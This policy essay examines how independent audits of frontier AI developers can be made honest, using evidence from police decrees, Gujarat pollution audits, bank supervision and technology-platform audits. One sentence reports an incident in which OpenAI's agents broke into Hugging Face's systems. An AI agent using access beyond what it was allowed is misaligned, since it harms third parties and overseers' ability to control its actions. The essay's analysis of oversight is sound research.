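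Goh (2020) compared the number of people killed by police in over 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had experienced some federal intervention. Official counts of these deaths are unreliable, so Goh used an independent database compiled from public records, news reports and volunteers. Deaths fell by 27% after the Justice Department opened an investigation. They fell by 29% under consent decrees with a court-appointed monitoring team, but did not change significantly under decrees without one. Deaths rose by 85% after technical assistance letters.

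The rise after letters deserves some scepticism because only a few departments received one. Goh does not know why it happened, but suggests that police forces may have treated the letters as a mild reprimand and carried on as before. That could explain why they did not improve, but it hardly explains such a large increase.

Deaths might have fallen anyway, because investigations usually follow a notorious incident and so may start in an unusually bad year. But this can't easily explain why only monitored decrees were followed by a significant fall, unless the courts happened to appoint monitors in departments that were about to improve.

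Walker's review supports the distinction between letters and enforceable agreements. The Justice Department sent letters to Miami and Cleveland in the early 2000s. Either abuse in both police departments grew substantially worse over the next few years, or the first investigators had overlooked it. The Justice Department had to investigate again and obtained binding agreements that required major reforms. Some early memoranda included the kind of step that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The Justice Department could ask a judge to turn its memorandum with Washington, DC, or Cincinnati into a consent decree if the city failed to comply.

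The monitors combine help with pressure. They report publicly on progress, and the first report on Washington's police was scathing. They also advise on new policies, mediate disputes between the police and the Justice Department, and teach departments how to carry out reforms. In Albuquerque, the monitoring team spent one entire reporting period on this kind of help. In two known cases, monitors exposed managers, and even some police chiefs, who were resisting the decree. They could report this resistance to a court, which a monitor with only an advisory role could not have done.

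Court decrees can cost a city millions of dollars and often run longer than their nominal five years. Walker reports that evaluations have generally been favourable, but that some departments slid back afterwards, and that no researcher has studied the full effect of the programme on even one department.

The programme has also depended on who was president. George W. Bush's administration started no new consent decrees, and Donald Trump's first administration suspended the programme. In March 2025, early in Trump's second term, The Marshall Project (2025) considered decrees unlikely for eight agencies where investigators had found violations but had not yet secured one. In May the administration moved to dismiss the agreements with Louisville and Minneapolis (NU Political Review, *When Oversight Ends*, 2025). Harmeet Dhillon, the official in charge, argued that consent decrees take control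 of policing away from local communities, where it belongs. Her argument for local ownership is least persuasive in a city where local control had already failed to stop the abuse.

### What a mandate adds to goodwill

A mandate helps an auditor most by letting it keep its access after a dispute. Without one, a developer that resents a finding can decline to invite the reviewer back. A police department can't end a consent decree by falling out with its monitor, because only the judge can release the department. The Los Angeles decree lasted from 2001 to 2013. Illinois offers something in between, since a developer may replace an auditor it dislikes, but the next one will have the same right to see the evidence.

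A mandate also covers companies that would never volunteer. By 1996, about 160 of the roughly 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's sample had joined the voluntary Responsible Care program, although these members were large and ran a third of the facilities. Frontier AI has so few developers that a voluntary scheme could cover most of the market if half a dozen companies signed up. However, the company that refused might be the one most likely to cause a disaster, and its competitors could not make it accept an auditor. A law can require it to accept one, if the company is large enough to meet the law's thresholds and does enough business in the jurisdiction for the penalties to matter.

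The consequences of a critical audit depend on how many responses are available to the regulator, as well as on the size of the largest penalty. Illinois officials have few options between a critical report and a lawsuit, and they may hesitate to sue over a moderate failing. Setting a deadline for fixing the fault, followed by an early second audit, would give them a proportionate first response. The power to suspend a release would give the developer more reason to cooperate at that stage.

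A developer's goodwill is still worth having, because its engineers will often know about a fault long before an auditor could find it. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that report and correct their own violations, which is a sensible way to encourage disclosure. An AI regulator could copy this policy, provided that the developer's fix is open to inspection and that companies with poor records get no reduction in inspections.

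## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors tend to report more honestly when the organisation they audit can't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. Researchers then assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. These false reports fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced the three reforms together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and even evaluators who refuse payment from them depend on them for access.

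### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 because the regulator's inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards. Every year, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

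Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The sample was all 473 plants required to have these audits in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. For 20% of the auditors' readings, staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring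 the same pollutants again at the same place. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

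Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. This suggests that auditors often made up a passing number without measuring anything, since an auditor who only wanted to flatter the client would gladly have reported a very low reading. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings actually met the standard, but auditors reported that about 85% did.

Under the new arrangement, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where only 14% belonged. Duflo and colleagues found that several audit firms working under both arrangements in the same year also reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery, so better firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

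About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Another experiment, run in the same state at the same time, doubled the number of inspections and had much less effect.

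The researchers can't separate the effects of the lottery, the central fund, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. They have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped on its own. Higher pay probably wasn't the whole explanation, since proper measurement added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs while average pay rose by only 21,000. The results may not carry over to other industries, because pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI developer, and Gujarat's regulator was unusually willing to punish.

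### When does honesty pay?

An invented example shows why the parts of such a reform work better together. Suppose an auditor can win a renewed contract worth 100 by shading a report, that is, by making the client look better than it is. If someone exposes the shading, the auditor keeps the 100 but loses 500 in penalties and other business. If the probability of exposure is *p*, the auditor's expected gain from shading is:

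100 − 500*p*

Shading earns the auditor 50 on average if the chance of exposure is 10%, and loses 50 if it is 30%. It breaks even at 20%, so above that the auditor does better by reporting honestly. The regulator would therefore need to back-check more than one report in five if every check exposed shading, and more than two in five if checks caught it only half the time. Missed shading would be a serious problem for AI audits that depend on judgement, because a second reviewer might disagree with the first without being able to show that the first was dishonest.

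Central assignment removes the gain of 100. An auditor who can't influence next year's assignment has no contract to win by pleasing this year's client, so the expected payoff from shading is −500*p*. Any chance of exposure then makes honesty more profitable than shading. But the client could still offer a bribe, and if it offered 60, the chance of exposure would have to be above 12%. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work, because an underpaid auditor can save money by inventing results even when there is nobody to please.

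### Factory auditors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Evidence from supply chains also suggests that the payer matters. Multinational companies commission audits of working conditions in the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the researchers did not assign payers at random, and suppliers that pay for their own audits might differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe.

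The same study also found that audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, were all male, or included someone who had audited the factory before. A central fund would not fix these problems. An AI auditor could be financially independent of a developer and still miss a dangerous practice because nobody on the team knew how to look for it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because many of the people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information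 from the FAA and that conflicts of interest had undermined the delegated checks. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

The case shows that a powerful regulator can lose the ability to question work it has handed over, though one disaster can't show that delegation always fails. American air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, and the agency could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace the manufacturers' own. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. The reform gave the FAA more control over who does the checking, but the manufacturers still pay those employees' salaries.

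An AI auditor that relies on tests run by the developer's staff would face a similar problem. Staff who answer to the manager responsible for a release date might feel the same pressure as Boeing's engineers did, even if the auditor who reads their results is independent.

### Do inspectors who move in lose their independence?

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools, and compared the arrangement with bank supervision. Regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks early. These examiners learn far more than occasional visitors would, but they also work every day alongside the people they are supposed to criticise.

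There is some evidence that examiners can lose their independence from the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its bank supervision. Staff described a culture too deferential to the banks, and one said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job. These were opinions from interviews held after supervision had clearly failed, so they may exaggerate how quickly examiners lose their independence.

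A stronger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), compared federal and state examiners who took turns examining the same American banks on a schedule set by law. Federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions, and the study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This is good evidence for alternating between two organisations, but the study didn't measure what happens when one examiner stays in the same building for years.

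The usual remedy for inspectors growing too familiar with a site is to rotate them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for up to seven years. In the supply-chain study, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, which is another reason to rotate them. But Gujarat's rotation rule did not keep auditors honest, probably because each new auditor also depended on the plant for its fee. A new auditor must also spend time learning how the organisation works, which could be a serious drawback at an AI developer whose systems change every few months. Replacing part of the team each year would preserve more of this knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

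A more basic difference from banking is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them or send them away. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR, and no law obliges it to keep METR's staff on its premises. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the parallel with banks is imperfect.

The number of people also differs greatly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. If so, they would have to rely on the developer's staff to tell them what is worth reading, which would weaken their independence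 even if they never befriended any of them.

### AI evaluators who take no money

Some AI evaluators are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic justified this by saying the work was urgent, and said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

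Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A critical report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Nobody has shown that it has influenced Accenture's evaluators, who had only just been appointed, but an outsider reading a favourable report would have reason to wonder whether it had.

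METR, by contrast, is funded by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses many free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. In one report, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

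Refusing payment removes the fee in the invented example, but the auditor still benefits from being invited back. This pressure has already affected a report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reports that the two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report. Paying them from a public fund would not have removed this concern, because they were thinking about outside investigations in general as well as their own future access, but a law making such investigations compulsory could have.

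An evaluator might also hope to sell itself to a developer. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four organisations to assess its work from the inside, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale is still a conflict of interest. A ban on fees that depend on an audit's result would not cover this conflict.

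Developers' bargaining power also affects how much work an evaluator can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. That is much better than inventing readings, as Gujarat's auditors did, but readers still learned less about the model than they would have from a full evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms and that only legal mandates would change this.

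### The researchers' open letter

In September 2026, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

Protection from retaliation could matter to a developer's own staff as well as to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote in a public post, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with complete control over its report would learn less at a company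 where employees were afraid to speak.

The letter's conditions would make it harder for a developer to edit a critical report or punish its author. They would not stop the developer from choosing a gentler evaluator the following year, unless "retaliation" included not renewing the contract. The signatories could refuse to work on worse terms, but the developer could then hire a consulting firm that had not signed. The letter may still help legislators, because it gives them conditions that many people in the field already accept.

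### Ways to make auditors less dependent

Several funding models would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend one model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

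A pooled levy could raise useful sums without costing developers much. For example, 0.1% of revenue would be $500,000 a year for a company with $500 million in revenue, and $20 million for one with $20 billion. But pooling the money would achieve little if each developer still chose its own auditor, because an auditor who wanted next year's work would still have to please the developer. The fund's managers would also need to be independent, because an industry body running it could favour auditors who were easy on its members.

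Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. It might therefore pay for careful checks on common failures and take less interest in the worst catastrophes, which are the main reason for auditing frontier developers.

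Random assignment deals more directly with the choice of auditor, and California's expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms did the same standard measurements, because AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mostly looks for deception by models, while SecureBio looks at biological risks. In some specialities there may be only one or two good teams. A public body could draw the lead auditor by lottery and let it hire specialists as subcontractors. Even a draw among three qualified teams would remove much of the incentive to please the developer, since a team could not improve its chances of being drawn by being lenient.

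Developers' fear of leaks is another obstacle to a lottery. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on one company, and a lottery would need at least as many teams as developers. It might be better to apply the restriction to individuals instead of whole organisations. According to Clubic, METR already does something similar at Anthropic, where the embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

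Cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between an auditor and a company it audits, reduce auditors' temptation to be lenient with a future employer. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, so that a developer's former staff can't immediately audit their old colleagues. Cooling-off periods are difficult to impose because so few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety have only a few hundred people working on it full time.

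A ban of several years might therefore drive good people out of auditing. A ban of perhaps a year would be easier to defend if it covered only the companies a person had audited or worked for and the audit fund paid part of the person's salary during the ban. California's enacted rule lets auditors seek a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, which leaves most of the temptation to go easy on a possible employer.

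Public funding would free auditors from relying on developers' money but expose them to politics. A government that wanted its country's AI companies to grow quickly could cut the budget after an unwelcome report, just as successive American presidents have expanded or suspended federal oversight of the police. Mixed funding would reduce this risk. METR combines philanthropy with money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But donors can also lose interest, and they have no duty to fund audits of every developer.

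Outsiders need a way to find out whether the auditor reported truthfully, whoever pays. For tests of a model, the developer could preserve the exact version that the auditor examined, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. For interviews and internal records, the second team could reread part of the evidence to see whether it supports the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies, but Illinois has not created one. Such a body could organise these checks and remove auditors whose reports repeatedly proved wrong.

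## How have compulsory and uninvited audits of technology companies worked?

Compulsory audits of technology companies have often missed problems that journalists, regulators or outside researchers found. Facebook passed a privacy assessment covering a period when it knew that a data firm had improperly obtained information on millions of users. Few employers published the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. In Europe, auditors of the largest online platforms report many failures but often withhold judgement on whether platforms met the duties that regulators are investigating. The clearest improvement came after researchers published the error rates of named face-analysis products in an audit that nobody had ordered or invited.

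### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection work, expected auditors to make sure companies kept the promises in their privacy policies (Gray 2018, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*).

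The FTC's order required less than that. Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and the assessor had to judge it. Facebook's managers wrote the criteria for that judgement. The company also chose a type of audit called an attestation, in which managers state that their controls work and an accountant looks for evidence to support the statement. PwC (2018), the accounting firm that Facebook hired, described what it had examined as "Management's Assertion". PwC's staff observed procedures and inspected documents rather than relying only on managers' word, but Facebook had selected the controls they tested.

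Gray argues that this method rarely uncovers blind spots. Most FTC privacy cases concern something a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, and managers are unlikely to list a control for a problem they have overlooked or would rather hide. A security expert whom Gray quotes says that an assessor checks that the company has a strong password policy, while a security auditor would apply a tougher test by trying to set up an account with a weak password. Google's assessments under a similar order covered only seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

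Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the quiz app that collected it. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that requested PwC's assessments of Facebook from the FTC. The assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found no problems. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reports that Facebook knew of the leak at the time, but that it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

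Either Facebook didn't tell PwC about the leak, which left PwC without a crucial fact, or it did and the accountants may have considered the leak irrelevant to their criteria. The order also banned Facebook from misrepresenting how much access outsiders had to users' data, and EPIC argues that the transfer broke this ban. But PwC was assessing only the part of the order about the privacy programme, so a clean report did not mean that Facebook had obeyed the rest. Facebook (2018) relied on this narrow scope in a letter to the FTC about how the assessment had treated businesses it had bought, pointing out that the order limited what the assessor had to evaluate.

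Press reports about Cambridge Analytica prompted the FTC to investigate Facebook again. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reported that by March 2019 the agency was also reviewing its approach to assessments, which critics said let companies choose the terms of their own oversight. That July the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order. Assessors now had to gather and test evidence independently, could not rely primarily on managers' statements, and needed the FTC's approval.

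A later assessor wrote that Facebook had "in effect, created a new Privacy Program". Outsiders cannot easily check this because the FTC blacked out much of the report before releasing it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from Meta and the assessor (MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). The scandal led to a much stricter mandate, but the public still has little evidence of how well the stricter audits work.

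### New York's law on hiring software

New York City avoided one of these problems by specifying what auditors must measure. Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US discrimination lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

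Few employers posted these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because they can't see how recruiters use the tools' scores. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score and the interview equally doesn't need an audit. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

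The same discretion may have skewed which audits were published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also decide that the law did not apply to its tool and publish nothing. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that performs badly, so the pressure on them comes mainly from publication, and those with bad results have the most reason to avoid it.

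Auditors have a lot of discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely leave them to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may also leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose this in the report.

Weak enforcement made matters worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance website, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's consumer agency had found one. The Comptroller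 was in effect back-checking the regulator, whose own figure made it look as if almost every employer was obeying the law.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. This should help with employers that post incomplete audits, but it will help less with those that post nothing. In a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller says that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Inspectors would need the power and time to ask such employers how they make hiring decisions.

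### Europe's yearly platform audits

Companies have much less room to decide that they are exempt from the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty in the Act. The duties range from simple ones, such as having a contact point for users, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, public debate or public health.

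These auditors have reported many failures. In the first round, which companies published in late 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion overall. That count overstates how badly the services did, because one failed duty normally makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with an independent 6% chance of failing each of 50 duties would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

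KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that the share of negative audit opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. But results for some duties got much worse. For example, the share of negative opinions on whether platforms promptly tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%.

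KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, calls the overall trend a steady improvement, but its percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If a platform met 80 of 100 duties and its auditor reached no conclusion on 15 of the 20 unmet duties, the share of positive opinions would rise from 80% to 94% without any improvement by the platform.

Auditors stay silent on some of the most important duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from an industry group that includes KPMG, EY and Deloitte, the firms that did 17 of the first 19 audits. In many cases, the guidance advises auditors to give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen, but Albert suspects that auditors also worry about legal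 trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. At least one legal scholar doubts that the Act allows such disclaimers, but by late 2025 the Commission had not formally objected.

In the latest round of audits, from late 2026, many auditors again gave no judgement where an investigation was open, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Some companies have yet to publish their reports from this round. Deloitte left out seven areas at the online shop Shein. KPMG said it could not assess several of TikTok's duties, including the protection of children. The Commission had by then reached a preliminary finding against TikTok on child protection, according to *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a Czech news report from ČT24.

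Most auditors judged systemic risks in the first round, but they mainly checked paperwork. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. They rarely asked whether the safeguard was good enough. In one typical case, an auditor recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without saying whether any recent feature had needed one. Auditors had no agreed benchmark for judging whether safeguards were adequate, and auditors of frontier AI also lack one.

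### What platforms did with the findings

Within a month of receiving an auditor's recommendations, a platform must write a report explaining how it will implement them or why it won't. This duty can achieve little, as the first audit of X, formerly Twitter, showed. The auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry guidance and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risks. One of its findings was that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm contributed to those risks. X refused to implement the resulting recommendations, arguing that the Commission might end up disagreeing with FTI.

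X then replaced FTI with BDO, an auditor that belonged to the industry group and gave no opinion where investigations were open. In the second round, X received no negative opinions on individual duties. Albert treats this as a possible sign of capture, and the timing looks bad, but companies can have other reasons for changing auditors. AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors between the first two rounds, used KPMG at first and by 2026 had FTI, which concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough.

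A platform can also keep failing its audits. In 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to check the age of all its visitors. The repeated finding at least makes it harder for Pornhub to claim it did not know about the problem.

The public sees only part of this. Platforms may remove confidential information from the published reports, but they must give the Commission the full version and explain each removal. Illinois will let AI developers redact the state's copy as well. Pinterest published its first audit report "with Redactions", according to the file name listed in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). Vague reporting may be a bigger problem than redaction, since Albert notes that researchers have consistently struggled to work out what methods and evidence the auditors used. Comparing one year with the next is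 also becoming harder, because in 2026 Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram and changed how it ranks risks.

### The regulator's own tests

The Commission has fined three platforms under the Act: X (€120 million, December 2025), Temu (€200 million, May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million, July 2026) (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). An audit can't have prompted any of these investigations, because the Commission opened each one before the platform's first audit report came out. AliExpress's fine concerned its duties to assess and reduce the risks of illegal products. In the first round of audits, KPMG had given no opinion on AliExpress's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

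The X case shows most clearly how the Commission uses audits. Part of the fine was for X's public archive of advertisements, which was difficult to search. X objected that its auditor, FTI, had given it a positive conclusion on this duty. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) rejected the argument, stating that the Commission did not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". The Commission also used the audit report against X. The Act requires platforms to let other software query the archive directly, and the auditors received an error message when they tried this. FTI, the harshest auditor of the first round, had apparently passed X on the duty even though its own test of part of that duty had failed.

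Commission staff learned more by using the archive as any member of the public would. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that each search took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even when there was nothing to find, because the tool waited for the user's browser to check for updates exactly 100 times. A French study had found that only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users were in the archive, and the Commission's own research supported this. Fabbri points out that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the case without confidential information. That would be much harder for systemic risks, where the evidence is often inside the company.

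### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++ guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They needed neither a mandate nor the companies' permission. They ran pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through each product, and compared error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

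Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions of their products within seven months of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Product | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate at the follow-up |
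|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The first audit did not name Amazon or Kairos, but both could read its finding that such software often failed on darker-skinned women. At the follow-up, their products still made more errors than those of any company the first audit had named. This suggests that companies respond more to being named than to learning that their industry has a problem.

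The comparison was not randomized, and without 2018 results for Amazon and Kairos we can't tell how much they had improved. The named companies also knew how the researchers would test them and may have tuned their products for similar photographs. Even so, naming probably explains a good part of the difference, because the improvements were fast and were largest for the demographic group the audit had focused on.

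Publicity worked here partly because the result was a number that customers and competitors could understand, and partly because the researchers could access the products without special permission. It works less well on a company that disputes the test. Amazon objected that the researchers had studied gender classification instead of the face matching that police forces used, and nobody could compel it to respond further.

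Publicity also can't replace access when the problem is inside the company. Outside testing of Facebook's website would not have revealed what Cambridge Analytica did with users' data. Journalists exposed it with the help of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Similarly, outside testers of frontier AI can measure how often a released model fails, but they can't examine a model that the developer uses only internally or see how managers decided it was safe.

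### Wording, enforcement or access?

| Audit | Wording of the mandate | Enforcement | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook assessments | Managers wrote the criteria, and the assessment covered only part of the order | The FTC acted after press reports | Unclear whether PwC knew of the leak |
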